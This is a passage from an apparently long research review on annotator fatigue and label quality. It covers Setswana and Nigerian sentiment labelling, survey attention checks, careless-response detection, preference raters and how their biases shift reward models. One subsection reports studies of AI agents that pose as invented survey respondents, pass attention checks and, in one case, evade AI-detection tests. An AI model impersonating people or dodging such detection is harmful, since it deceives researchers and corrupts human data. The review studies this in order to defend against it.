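This could simply reflect the trend across batches. The average gap between the first and last label was under a day in batches 1 and 2 and over 20 days in batch 7. Anything else that changed steadily over the ten weeks would also correlate with agreement.

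The paper reports the effect for all tweets pooled and for batch averages, but not within any single batch. But its figures show that the effect exists within at least one. If agreement depended only on the batch, no large group of tweets could score above 0.92, the kappa of the best batch. The 901 tweets labelled within a minute scored 0.98, so they must have had higher agreement than other tweets from the same batch. By similar arithmetic, differences between batches can explain at most about three quarters of the gap between 0.98 and 0.65.

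Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that academic pressure spread the labelling out over time. The first three batches fell during normal lectures, batch 5 coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and batch 7 ran into preparation for the end of the semester. This explains why the students worked at different times, but not why working at different times should make them disagree. Deadlines could also have lowered agreement directly, by leaving the students tired or hurried. The length of the gap seems to matter little beyond a certain point, since the kappas for batch 5, which took nine days, and batch 7, which took a month, differ by only 0.04.

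The students' standards may also have drifted apart from day to day. People can change their labels a great deal over a few weeks. When the annotators studied by Markiewicz and colleagues relabelled their first 30 dialogues, they kept only 65% of their original influence-technique labels on average. Yet agreement between annotators didn't fall, so people can change their labels without disagreeing more with each other. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* that researchers should measure annotators' agreement with themselves as well as with each other. The Setswana project had no repeated tweets for measuring self-agreement, but its researchers recommend relabelling a few practice tweets at the start of each new batch.

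At the top of the table, kappa falls from 0.98 to 0.80 when the labels are more than a minute apart, and is the same whether they are minutes or hours apart. Drift between days can't explain this fall, because annotators' standards don't change that much in a few minutes.

A more likely explanation is that the students did some of the early work side by side. According to the paper, they worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels. But for a quarter of the tweets, all three students labelled the tweet within the same minute, and very few tweets had labels between a minute and an hour apart. People working separately would drift further apart. If two people start together and each take an average of 10 seconds per tweet, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, they will typically be more than two minutes apart after 100 tweets. To stay within a minute of each other for hundreds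 of tweets, the students probably had to wait for one another, and they could have talked while they waited.

This evidence is circumstantial, but it matters for other projects. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the near-perfect agreement to similar energy levels and readings of borderline cases, and they recommend live online sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets. If the agreement came from conversation, such sessions would raise kappa without necessarily making the labels more accurate.

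The real decline would then also be smaller than it looks. Kappa was 0.80 on the tweets that the students labelled minutes or hours apart. If that is closer to their agreement when working separately, kappa fell by 0.20, not 0.32, to reach 0.60 in the last batch.

### A similar fall in Nigerian languages

Agreement also fell in a much larger project. For *NaijaSenti*, Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues (2022) had teams of three native speakers label around 30,000 tweets in each of four Nigerian languages, in batches of 1,000. Agreement declined over 30 batches in the three languages they tracked (Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá), although they had expected it to improve with experience. It fell least in Igbo and stayed above 0.5 only in Yorùbá. They didn't test possible causes.

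After each batch, the annotators discussed the tweets that all three had labelled differently, and the organisers updated the guidelines. Agreement fell anyway, so regular discussion doesn't reliably prevent a decline.

Part of the fall could come from the statistic Muhammad and colleagues used, Fleiss' kappa. Like Cohen's kappa, it can fall without any new disagreement when one label becomes more common, which is why *AfriSenti* uses free-marginal kappa. If agreement stays at 80% while one of three labels grows from a third of the total to 70%, and the other two split the rest evenly, Fleiss' kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.57. A growing share of neutral tweets could therefore lower the curve, but the Setswana decline doesn't have this problem.

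### Little evidence about fatigue within a session

At nine seconds per tweet, a batch of 500 takes 75 minutes, but the students spread the last one over a month. The paper's progress plots, which count a pause of an hour or more as rest, show that they split later batches into more sessions with longer rests. If tiredness within a session had been the main cause of the decline, the extra rest should have helped, but agreement kept falling. The decline occurred over the students' tenure, and the paper doesn't report agreement by position within a session.

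One student who lost interest before the exams could have caused the whole decline, because each of the three students belongs to two of the three pairs. If the other two had continued to agree on 94% of tweets, as in batch 1, while this student agreed with each of them on only 55%, kappa would be 0.60, the same as in batch 7. Separate kappas for each pair would show whether one student was responsible.

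Researchers could use the timestamps to test for fatigue within sessions. The research group behind the study, Data Science for Social Impact, has publicly released *setswana-sentiment*, which contains 3,555 tweets with metadata for each annotator. Researchers could check whether each student agreed less with the other two late in a session, excluding tweets that all three labelled at the same time. But the other two may also have been tired when they labelled the same tweet, and with so few students, only a large effect would be convincing.

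Agreement in preference datasets could decline in a similar way without showing in a single overall figure. Developers can check by calculating agreement for each week. A fall would be harder to interpret than it is for sentiment, because two raters may come to value different things in an answer without either becoming careless. Developers also need to check the starting level, since raters who compare notes in their first week will make agreement in later weeks look worse.

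## Attention checks placed early and late

Most experiments that put the same attention check early for some people and late for others come from surveys. Like crowd annotators, survey participants work alone at a screen for small payments, and researchers recruit both groups on platforms such as Prolific. But many online surveys take only a few minutes and ask varied questions, while the hate-speech annotators answered the same questions about 50 tweets in a row. The survey experiments are therefore better evidence about the first few minutes of a task than about the third hour of a monotonous one.

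### Thirty seconds against five and a half minutes

YouGov, a polling company, tested the placement of an attention check in a survey that took a median of about eight minutes. The check told respondents to select both "very interested" and "not at all interested" when asked about their interest in politics. A random half saw it after about 30 seconds and the rest after about 5.5 minutes. The late group passed about 7 percentage points more often (p < 0.01), although YouGov had expected more failures later on, as people tired.

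The wording may explain part of this. The phrase "still reading closely" in the instruction is odd for someone who has just begun. Questions about interest in politics are common in surveys, so a respondent who hasn't settled in yet may answer honestly without noticing the instruction. After five minutes, people know what a normal question in this survey looks like and may be quicker to spot a strange one.

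Dropouts could also explain the gap. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who start a survey would pass the check wherever it appears, and the other 30 would fail. If 9 of those 30 quit within five minutes, the late pass rate is 70 out of 91, or 77%, although nobody has become more attentive. Surveys that recruit through social media can lose many respondents, according to *Don't Save the Demographics for Last*. But dropouts can explain the gap only if the early group includes people who later quit. If YouGov counted only completed surveys, neither group includes them. Its article gives no dropout figures.

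YouGov also found that removing a line break between the instruction and the question raised the pass rate by about 7 points, as much as moving the check five minutes later did. The gain came mainly from people with small screens, who may not have seen the whole instruction without scrolling. Pass rates depend on the check as well as the person, so it is risky to compare an early check with a late one that is worded differently.

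A much larger set of experiments found no general advantage for either position. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) covers five surveys with 15,159 participants, in which researchers randomly placed various measures of data quality early, in the middle or late. Position had mostly modest effects, which went in both directions. If each survey divided its roughly 3,000 participants evenly among the three positions, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.5-point difference between two positions on a check that 85% of people pass. A general effect as large as YouGov's should therefore have shown up, so YouGov's result probably depends partly on the particular check it used.

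### Questionnaires with hundreds of items

People may need longer than eight minutes to tire. Bowling, Gibson and DeSimone (2022), in *Stop With the Questions Already!*, gave participants a questionnaire of more than 300 items and randomly placed one block of scales at the beginning or the end. Each participant also recruited someone who knew them to describe their personality, attitudes and behaviour. If people stop reading near the end, their answers there should match these descriptions less well. The late scales performed about as well as the early ones in both the first study (244 participants) and the second (461 people from Prolific).

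This is a better test than a pass rate because it measures the quality of the answers, but it can miss a sizeable minority who answer randomly. Suppose that self-descriptions and outside descriptions correlate at 0.5 when people pay attention and at zero when they answer randomly. If 10% of the late group answer randomly, the correlation falls to about 0.45. Detecting that drop on a single scale, with the customary 80% chance, takes about 3,800 people in each group. With 230 in each, a researcher could reliably detect only a fall to about 0.28, which would require more than 40% of the late group to answer randomly. Combining scales helps, but detecting 10% with groups of 230 would take about 16 scales with independent errors. People willing to recruit a partner for a study are also probably more committed than most.

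Other experiments did find worse answers at the end. Neuert (2024), in *The Effect of Question Positioning on Data Quality in Web Surveys*, found that several indicators of data quality were lower when a question came last, both in an eye-tracking study and in an online survey. The eye-tracking study appears to be the one described in the conference abstract *Respondents Attention and Response Behavior in Web Survey*, in which 130 people answered eight items about impulsive behaviour at the start or end of a questionnaire while an eye tracker recorded where they looked and for how long. The planned measures also included skipped items and how much people varied their answers. Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at the words at all, but a shorter look may also mean that a practised reader needed less time.

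Survey length can have a large effect when respondents have an easy way to save effort. *Exhaustive or Exhausting Evidence on Respondent Fatigue in Long Surveys* found that people skip more questions as a survey goes on, so an extra hour lowers a household's reported food spending by 25%. Similar effects appeared in phone surveys with people who already knew the questions. Annotators often can't skip items, but they may be able to save effort in a similar way by answering "no" for a tweet or "tie" for two chatbot answers.

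Bowling, Gibson and colleagues (2021), in *Will the questions ever end?*, followed individuals through a questionnaire and found that they became more careless as they went. They estimated that a questionnaire should have no more than 176 items if at least 90% of participants are to answer no more than a fifth of them carelessly. These findings are compatible with the 2022 experiments by two of the same researchers, although the results seem to conflict. Even if one participant in ten stopped reading two thirds of the way through, the validity of the late scales would barely change in samples of that size.

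### Finding the item at which someone stops trying

*When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (Welz and Alfons, 2023) presents a method for finding people who become careless partway through. The method searches each person's answers for the point where their behaviour changes, and needs no attention checks or known correct answers. It combines two measures because some careless people answer at random while others repeat themselves.

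The first measure is how well a person's answers fit together. A neural network compresses all of someone's answers into a few numbers, one for each trait the questionnaire covers, and then tries to reconstruct the answers from those numbers. It can do this fairly well for attentive people, since someone who reports worrying a lot will probably also report feeling tense. Random answers are much harder to reconstruct. The error for person i on item j is

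RE_ij = ((x_ij − x̂_ij) / (L_j − 1))²

where x_ij is the actual answer, x̂_ij is the reconstruction and L_j is the number of answer options. On a five-point scale, an answer of 5 that the network reconstructs as 2 has an error of (3/4)², or 0.56.

The second measure, repetition, is the length of the longest repeating sequence that includes a given answer, such as 3-3-3-3 or 1-2-1-2. A statistical test then compares the averages of both measures before and after each item in the questionnaire. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold, the method marks the item where it occurs as the point of change.

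Welz and Alfons tested this on simulated answers to a 300-item questionnaire. When the method detected a change, its estimate of where the change occurred was off by two or three items on average. In the main simulations, it missed 18% to 26% of careless respondents, depending on the threshold. It almost never missed people who repeated a pattern, but it missed more than half of those who switched to random answers. It also failed to detect people who became careless for a while and then started paying attention again.

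They then applied it to a 300-item personality questionnaire that about 21,000 people had completed online. The method flagged 181 of them (0.9%) at the strictest threshold and 856 (4.1%) at the loosest, with the change coming near item 145 on average. The loosest threshold allows false alarms for about 1% of attentive people, so roughly 210 of those 856 may have been attentive throughout. But the researcher who collected the data had already removed 1,455 people for giving the same answer too many times in a row, and some of them may have started out attentive. The change can also be for the better, as with one person who seemed to answer carelessly until item 63 and attentively from then on.

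A group this small may not show up in average accuracy. Suppose 100 annotators each label 90% of yes/no items correctly, and halfway through the session four of them start guessing. If the other 96 improve to 91.7% with practice, average accuracy stays at 90%, even though half of the labels from those four are now wrong. In a preference project with ten raters, if one starts guessing halfway through, 5% of all the labels are guesses.

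The method would need changes to work for annotators. Its neural network relies on everyone answering the same items, but annotators usually get different ones. A project could replace the network's reconstructions with predictions based on other raters' choices, and look for a point after which a rater becomes harder to predict. Repetition would be less informative with only two options, because short patterns would often occur by chance.

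### What a pass rate misses

Ordinary attention checks are too far apart to show when such a change happens. Welz and Alfons cite advice to use at most three in a questionnaire, 50 to 100 items apart. If someone passes one check and fails the next, the change could have happened anywhere in between. At that spacing, a preference rater who spends three minutes on each comparison would see a check every two and a half to five hours.

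The checks are also easy enough that a tired rater can pass them and still miss a factual error in a long answer. Someone who does many surveys or labelling jobs may learn to recognise the usual kinds of check and look for them while skimming everything else. Their pass rate would then rise with experience even as they read less.

Removing people who fail attention checks can create an apparent decline in attention or hide a real one. Researchers routinely screen out inattentive respondents at the start of a survey, according to *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates*. Suppose everyone has a 90% chance of passing any check, early or late. If a project keeps only those who passed the first check, the pass rate falls from 100% on the first to 90% on the second, even though nobody's attention changed. If it removes everyone who failed either check,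 the pass rate is 100% on both, no matter how much people tired. To measure change over a session, researchers need the results from before any exclusions.

Attention-check pass rates by position from paid labelling jobs would be more relevant to preference rating than any of these surveys. The Mechanical Turk experiment with the zebras and the sailboat collected 34,998 checks, but the averages for its four groups combine early and late checks. Even a breakdown by position would cover only about 40 minutes of work for the average worker. Companies that mix checks into day-long shifts could measure the change over much longer, as long as they keep the records of workers they dismiss.

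### AI agents that pass the checks

Attention checks were designed to catch inattentive people, but AI systems can now pass them. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that used OpenAI's o4-mini to fill in surveys as an invented person with a given age, education and income. The program took 20 attention checks 300 times each and made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%.

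Much smaller models can do this too. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested three freely available models that run on a single computer, and all three passed every attention check embedded in the survey's text and image pages. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents complete a survey 40 times each. Three of the agents cost nothing beyond the computer and electricity, and the most expensive cost $1.81 per survey. Every agent failed at least one of the tests designed to detect AI, but no single test reliably detected all nine.

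Researchers disagree about how many survey responses come from such agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five separated the two groups well, including hidden instructions that only a machine would read and checks for unusual typing. The attention check was not one of the five. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of these tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of those tested in person. Some of the failures may have come from people who looked up or pasted answers.

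A study funded by Prolific found far fewer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's own detection tool flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, thinks the flagged responses came mostly from old-fashioned scripted bots, because the answers were poor, unlike those of modern chatbots. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the tool.

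Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing a check in isolation is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its users over many surveys. Gordon is one of the co-authors, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific. Zhang and colleagues' results give the argument some support. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, avoided detection every time, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Every agent built without that knowledge was caught. However, Rilla and colleagues tested cheap agents, which make cost a weaker defence unless a platform also uses tests that catch them.

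When measuring changes over a session, the more worrying case may be a person who starts the work and hands it to an AI agent when it gets boring. Suppose 100 workers pass 95% of their early checks. Later, ten of them hand the task to agents that pass 99.8%, and the other 90 workers slip to 94.5%. The overall pass rate is still 95%, although a tenth of the workers have stopped doing the task. The Mechanical Turk checks from 2017 predate this problem, but a steady pass rate in 2026 is weaker evidence that people are still paying attention.

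Rilla and colleagues found that AI agents differed from people far more in their written answers than in their timing or self-ratings. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign of AI use. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants recruited through Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. That is much higher than the 6% of Prolific respondents who failed the tests for AI agents, perhaps because many people do most of a survey themselves and use a chatbot only for the writing. Preference raters who only click on the better answer leave no text to examine. Asking them for a short written reason at random points in the shift would provide some, and would also show whether their reasons become less detailed over time.

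## Preference raters for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on preference raters' choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

No published study seems to have isolated how a comparison's position in the task affects the quality of raters' choices. The closest study covers only 20 comparisons per person, and it tests whether raters' scores drift, not whether their choices get worse. Other studies measure how often people contradict themselves after days or weeks, but those contradictions aren't evidence of fatigue.

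### Two texts and often no right answer

The road-image annotators took about a second per answer, while comparing two written chatbot answers took an average of 79 seconds in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026). The pairs in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) averaged 356 words including the prompt, even after the longest tenth were left out.

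Raters often disagree about which answer is better. In the data from de Langis and colleagues, two raters made the same choice 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Broukhim and colleagues list earlier projects with agreement of 60% to 77%. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, so there may be no right answer against which to judge a tired rater's choice.

Label quality could decline more in preference rating than in labelling images or tweets, because raters have to remember one answer while reading the other and can save more effort by skimming. De Langis and colleagues found that raters skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the answer they rejected. If raters skip more as a shift goes on, they will miss more of the errors late in an answer.

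Translation research suggests how much a quick reading can miss. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), annotators who spent a median of 34 seconds per passage marked 0.65 errors in each. A group chosen by stricter standards followed the same procedure, took 2.46 minutes and marked 3.34 errors. But the groups were made up of different people, so we can't tell how many errors one person would miss by speeding up.

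There are also reasons to expect a smaller decline. A rater who spends 79 seconds on each comparison makes about 45 an hour, while a road-image annotator gives about 4,000 answers. The topics change from one pair to the next, and growing leniency cancels out because it applies to both answers in a pair. A tired rater can still recognise an answer that is plainly wrong, and if two answers are equally good, choosing carelessly between them does not reduce accuracy.

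A decline in accuracy would be harder to detect among preference raters, however. If one answer in each pair is better and two raters independently pick it 75.5% of the time, they will agree on 63% of pairs. If both raters' accuracy then drops by five points, their agreement falls by 4.6 points, compared with 7.5 points for two annotators who start at 90% accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller drop, a researcher would need about 1,800 pairs from the start of sessions and 1,800 from the end, each labeled by two raters. For the annotators who start at 90%, about 470 at each end would be enough.

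### Scores over twenty comparisons

Broukhim and colleagues recruited people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to read the answers or hear them in a synthetic voice. The analysis included 94 raters. Each received 20 pairs in random order, scored both answers from 1 to 100, and then chose one or declared a tie. Sessions averaged 27 minutes for text and 47 minutes for audio.

Raters' time per comparison fell by 16% for text and 8.6% for audio with each standard deviation of trial number (about 5.8 comparisons), or by about 43% and 26% from the first comparison to the last. Scores stayed level, with a slope of 0.03 points per standard deviation (p = 0.96). Broukhim and colleagues conclude that raters had become more efficient rather than less careful, and that sessions of up to an hour are viable.

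The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the slope of 0.03 is for the audio raters, who were the reference group in the regression. The estimated slope for text raters is 0.90 higher, which implies that their scores rose by about 3 points between the first comparison and the last. A rough 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 6.6. Text raters may therefore have grown more lenient, as Bing's judges did, or they may not have changed.

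Average scores are also weak evidence of the quality of the choices. A rater who stops reading after the first paragraph can keep giving scores that average 70. Agreement by position would be a better test, but Broukhim and colleagues don't report it, and their only attention check came at the start.

One of their follow-up experiments shows that average scores can hide raters who barely distinguish between answers. Raters in one condition also listened to the earlier conversation, with a single voice reading both speakers. Ten of these 22 raters (45%) gave nearly the same score to everything, with a standard deviation under 10 points, compared with only 9% in a similar condition with two voices. When the researchers split the single-voice group by speed, they found that the faster half didn't distinguish between the answers at all in their scores. This result compares different raters and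 doesn't track changes within a session, but it is a reason not to assume that faster raters are simply more practised.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) gives the only hourly figures for declining quality. Fifteen professional annotators worked in three groups of five. Du reports "quality degradation" of 0.08 per hour for the group that made simple two-way choices, 0.06 for the group that used a five-point scale, and 0.03 for the group that used sliders to show support for and opposition to each answer. Du doesn't define the quality measure or give a margin of error. If the measure runs from 0 to 1, a rater making two-way choices would lose 0.64 over an eight-hour day, which is hard to believe. One annotator who tired quickly could also explain much of the difference between such small groups, so these figures are too weak to use in planning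 shifts.

Some researchers try to prevent fatigue instead of measuring it. For *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generation, raters compared 200 pairs of images and could take breaks at any time, so that tiredness wouldn't systematically affect the later comparisons. The researchers also shuffled the pairs separately for each group of raters, but everyone in a group saw the same order. If a whole group tired, its majority votes on the last pairs would still be less reliable.

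### Raters of translations and summaries

People who evaluate translations also have to read two texts closely. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which annotators marked the errors in a German translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. The annotators got about 0.17 seconds faster with each passage, and 0.20 seconds faster with a more detailed method that also required them to classify each error. Some of their breaks lasted several hours, so they sped up over a batch, not over a single session.

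In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators correct an AI system's marks of likely errors. Most of the speed-up came in the first 15% of the work, which suggests that it came from practice. The translators made as many corrections at the end as at the beginning, which the researchers say rules out a growing habit of accepting the AI's marks without checking. The steady count is good evidence that the translators weren't simply clicking through, but it doesn't show whether their corrections were right.

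Both studies included attention checks, in which the researchers replaced part of a translation with random words. The checks were fairly demanding. Without AI help, annotators marked the garbled words in only 56% of cases, although they scored the garbled version below the original in 86%. The published pass rates combine early and late checks, but Kocmi and colleagues have released their data, so it may be possible to calculate pass rates by position. Those rates would come from a task closer to preference rating than image labelling is.

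Agreement between annotators seems to have risen with experience in one study. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) used six trained annotators at Google, who earned a daily rate regardless of how much they did. After six months of picking the best of five summaries, they switched to a new interface, where they ranked as many of the top summaries as they chose. Their agreement on the best summary (average kappa) was 0.59 with the old interface. With the new one it was 0.46 overall and 0.52 in the last 100 annotations.

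Gooding and colleagues attribute the rise to growing familiarity with the interface. That is plausible, but a difference of 0.06 based on 100 annotations could be chance. The rise was also measured over the raters' tenure, not within a session.

### Reading behaviour and agreement

A record of how raters read could show a loss of effort before it affects many labels. De Langis and colleagues collected such a record, called PreferRead, from 300 people who each compared ten pairs. The text was blurred except near the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed what each person was reading.

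Raters reread a section in 54% of comparisons. They reread the answer they chose more often (38%) than the one they rejected (25%). Rereading was more common when two raters agreed, and the researchers take it as a sign of careful work. But raters who went back and forth between the two answers tended to disagree more. Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed.

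Close pairs most likely make raters both hesitate and disagree, so a rater who speeds up during a session could be getting easier pairs, becoming practised or taking less care. The share of words read doesn't help distinguish these explanations, since it was 58% when raters agreed and 57% when they disagreed.

Because the pairs came in random order, researchers could look for fatigue by testing whether each rater rereads less from the first pair to the tenth. De Langis and colleagues don't report this, but their data are public. The test should include the 1.9% of comparisons that they removed because the rater had read less than a tenth of the words. Some of those may have been accidental clicks, but in others the rater may have given up.

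### The same choice three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Same side after three days |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

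A person who favours one answer 80% of the time will choose the same side twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The result is therefore consistent with people having real but unsteady preferences. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The changes also include cases where someone later called the answers about the same, as well as reversals.

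Du reports similar self-agreement of 0.73 for two-way choices after a week, although the weaknesses of that study apply here too.

These figures don't measure fatigue. A rater can be fresh on both days and still choose differently, because the answers are close or a different quality seems important the second time. A rater who is tired on both days might repeat a choice by always picking the longer answer.

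Repeated translation ratings can't reveal fatigue either. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators redo their work after two months with the passages in the same order, so an annotator who was tired at the hundredth passage the first time was probably about as tired there the second time. The annotators' scores correlated at only 0.40 with their own earlier scores, compared with 0.48 between different groups of annotators. If lasting personal standards explained most of the disagreement between people, annotators should have agreed more with their own earlier scores than with other people's. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from differences between occasions, but those include everything from mood to chance.

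The repeated similarity ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* looked steadier, but staying within one point of the first rating is a lenient test, because two different people's ratings were also that close for 78% to 84% of pairs.

The low test–retest figures matter for proposals to pay raters according to their consistency. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a scheme in which raters label some items twice and the employer judges their effort by how often the two labels agree. The scheme assumes that a fully committed rater will be highly consistent. If careful people reverse their choice on a third of comparisons, the scheme would penalise them for having weak preferences. It would also reward anyone who followed a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer.

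### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't record a stable preference. They examined PRISM, in which 1,500 people scored language models' answers out of 100, and PluriHarms, in which people scored how harmful a prompt was. The same person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

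In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person gave different scores to the same answer to the same prompt. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 57% of these 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion to report. They selected the cases because the scores differed, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves on identical items.

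In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points lower than the other half's. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The effects of inconsistency therefore don't necessarily cancel out when many people vote.

However, the researchers' measure of inconsistency could produce part of this link. Someone who scores almost every prompt above 90 has little room to give similar prompts scores 15 points apart, so very strict annotators will tend to look consistent. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes. Comparing the results with random removal, and comparing annotators with similar average scores, would show how much of the change is due to inconsistency.

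Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as an explanation for their results, noting that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and content of the prompts. This is evidence against pure carelessness but not against fatigue, since a tired person can pass an easy check and still rely on superficial wording. They don't report inconsistency by position in the session, so their results can't show whether it grows over time.

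### A hypothesis about raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful work changes what raters prefer. They define a rater's state as the person's current emotions, attention and self-control. They suggest that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that immediately acknowledge feelings, offer unconditional approval, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

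Nobody has tested this hypothesis on preference raters. It is based on research and journalism about content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have seen disturbing material under pressure and with little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about preference rating. The strain of moderation and labelling could carry over if the same people also rate preferences, or strain could arise during preference rating when prompts concern abuse or self-harm.

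They make five predictions:

- Raters' liking for unconditionally validating answers will grow with their total exposure to distressing content.
- Models trained on the affected choices will show the emotional style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters under different conditions will differ most on emotional prompts.
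- When a user is distressed, affected models will spend more of the answer on validation and less on redirecting the user.
- On prompts that could call for either support or a safety refusal, affected models will lean towards support.

Only the first prediction is about the raters, and testing it requires companies' private records. The other four are about finished models, where a warm style could have many causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list several, including a company's deliberate choice to make its model emotionally engaging. Confirming these four would therefore be weak evidence that strained raters caused the warm style.

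Preference data with rater identities and times would allow a more direct test of the hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that it would be weaker if raters' choices didn't drift within sessions, or if the drift disappeared after accounting for prompt topics, model versions and changes to the instructions. But drift alone wouldn't confirm the hypothesis, because boredom could also cause drift. In their account, the cause is exposure to distressing material, so ten minutes of prompts about abuse could matter more than three hours of prompts about recipes. A good test would place distressing prompts at random points in the session and compare choices on the same ordinary pairs before and after them.

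### How a decline reaches the reward model

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. The model gives each answer a score, or reward, r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If a share P of raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference is

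r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose that careful raters prefer A 80% of the time, so the reward difference is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Now suppose that tired raters choose at random in 20% of labels. The share that favours A falls to

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74

and the learned difference shrinks to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The reward model still ranks A above B, but it treats the gap as about a quarter smaller. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 1.05 more precise without bringing it back to 1.39.

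If raters' random choices shrink all reward differences by a similar proportion, developers can largely compensate by training the language model harder on the reward. But tired raters may guess more often on some pairs than on others. If they mostly guess on pairs of long, technical answers, the reward model will understate differences in quality more for those answers than for short conversations.

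A shared shortcut does a different kind of damage. Take pairs that are evenly matched except that one answer is longer. Suppose that raters choose each answer equally often in the first half of their sessions, but choose the longer one 60% of the time in the second half. Overall, the longer answer wins

0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.55

of the comparisons. The reward model learns a length bonus of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, even though the extra length adds nothing. More labels from raters with the same habit only confirm the 55%. If half of the tired raters leaned towards longer answers and the other half equally towards shorter ones, the effects would cancel.

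Majority voting amplifies a bias that raters share. If three raters judge each pair independently and each has a 55% chance of choosing the longer answer, the majority chooses it 57.5% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority verdicts would learn a length bonus of 0.30.

The 60% in this example is invented. Broukhim and colleagues found that longer answers got higher scores and that the effect was stronger in text than in audio. They don't report whether the effect grew over the session.

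Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same arithmetic for emotional strain. If strain raises the preference for a validating answer by 15 points in a fifth of labels, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the answer's reward rises by 0.12. They also calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and shared conditions give the labels within each group a correlation of 0.1, the raters' average is only as precise as that of 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the bias harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

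Training the language model can then magnify a small bonus. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of a favoured answer by e^(bonus/λ). A length bonus of 0.20 therefore multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.22 if λ is 1 and by 7.4 if λ is 0.1. Actual training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, so the formula shows how the effect depends on the penalty but doesn't predict its size.

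A label's position in the session can also bias a reward model that learns from response times. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) treats quick choices as a sign of strong preferences, because people often take longer over close decisions. Since some raters are faster than others, the method compares times only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one rater or one session. But the text raters in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment became about 43% faster within a single session. Unless the method allows for that speed-up, it will tend to treat late choices as stronger preferences than early ones. Comparing each choice only with others made at about the same point in the session would reduce the problem, but developers would need to know the order in which each rater worked.

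## What AI training and oversight datasets record and control

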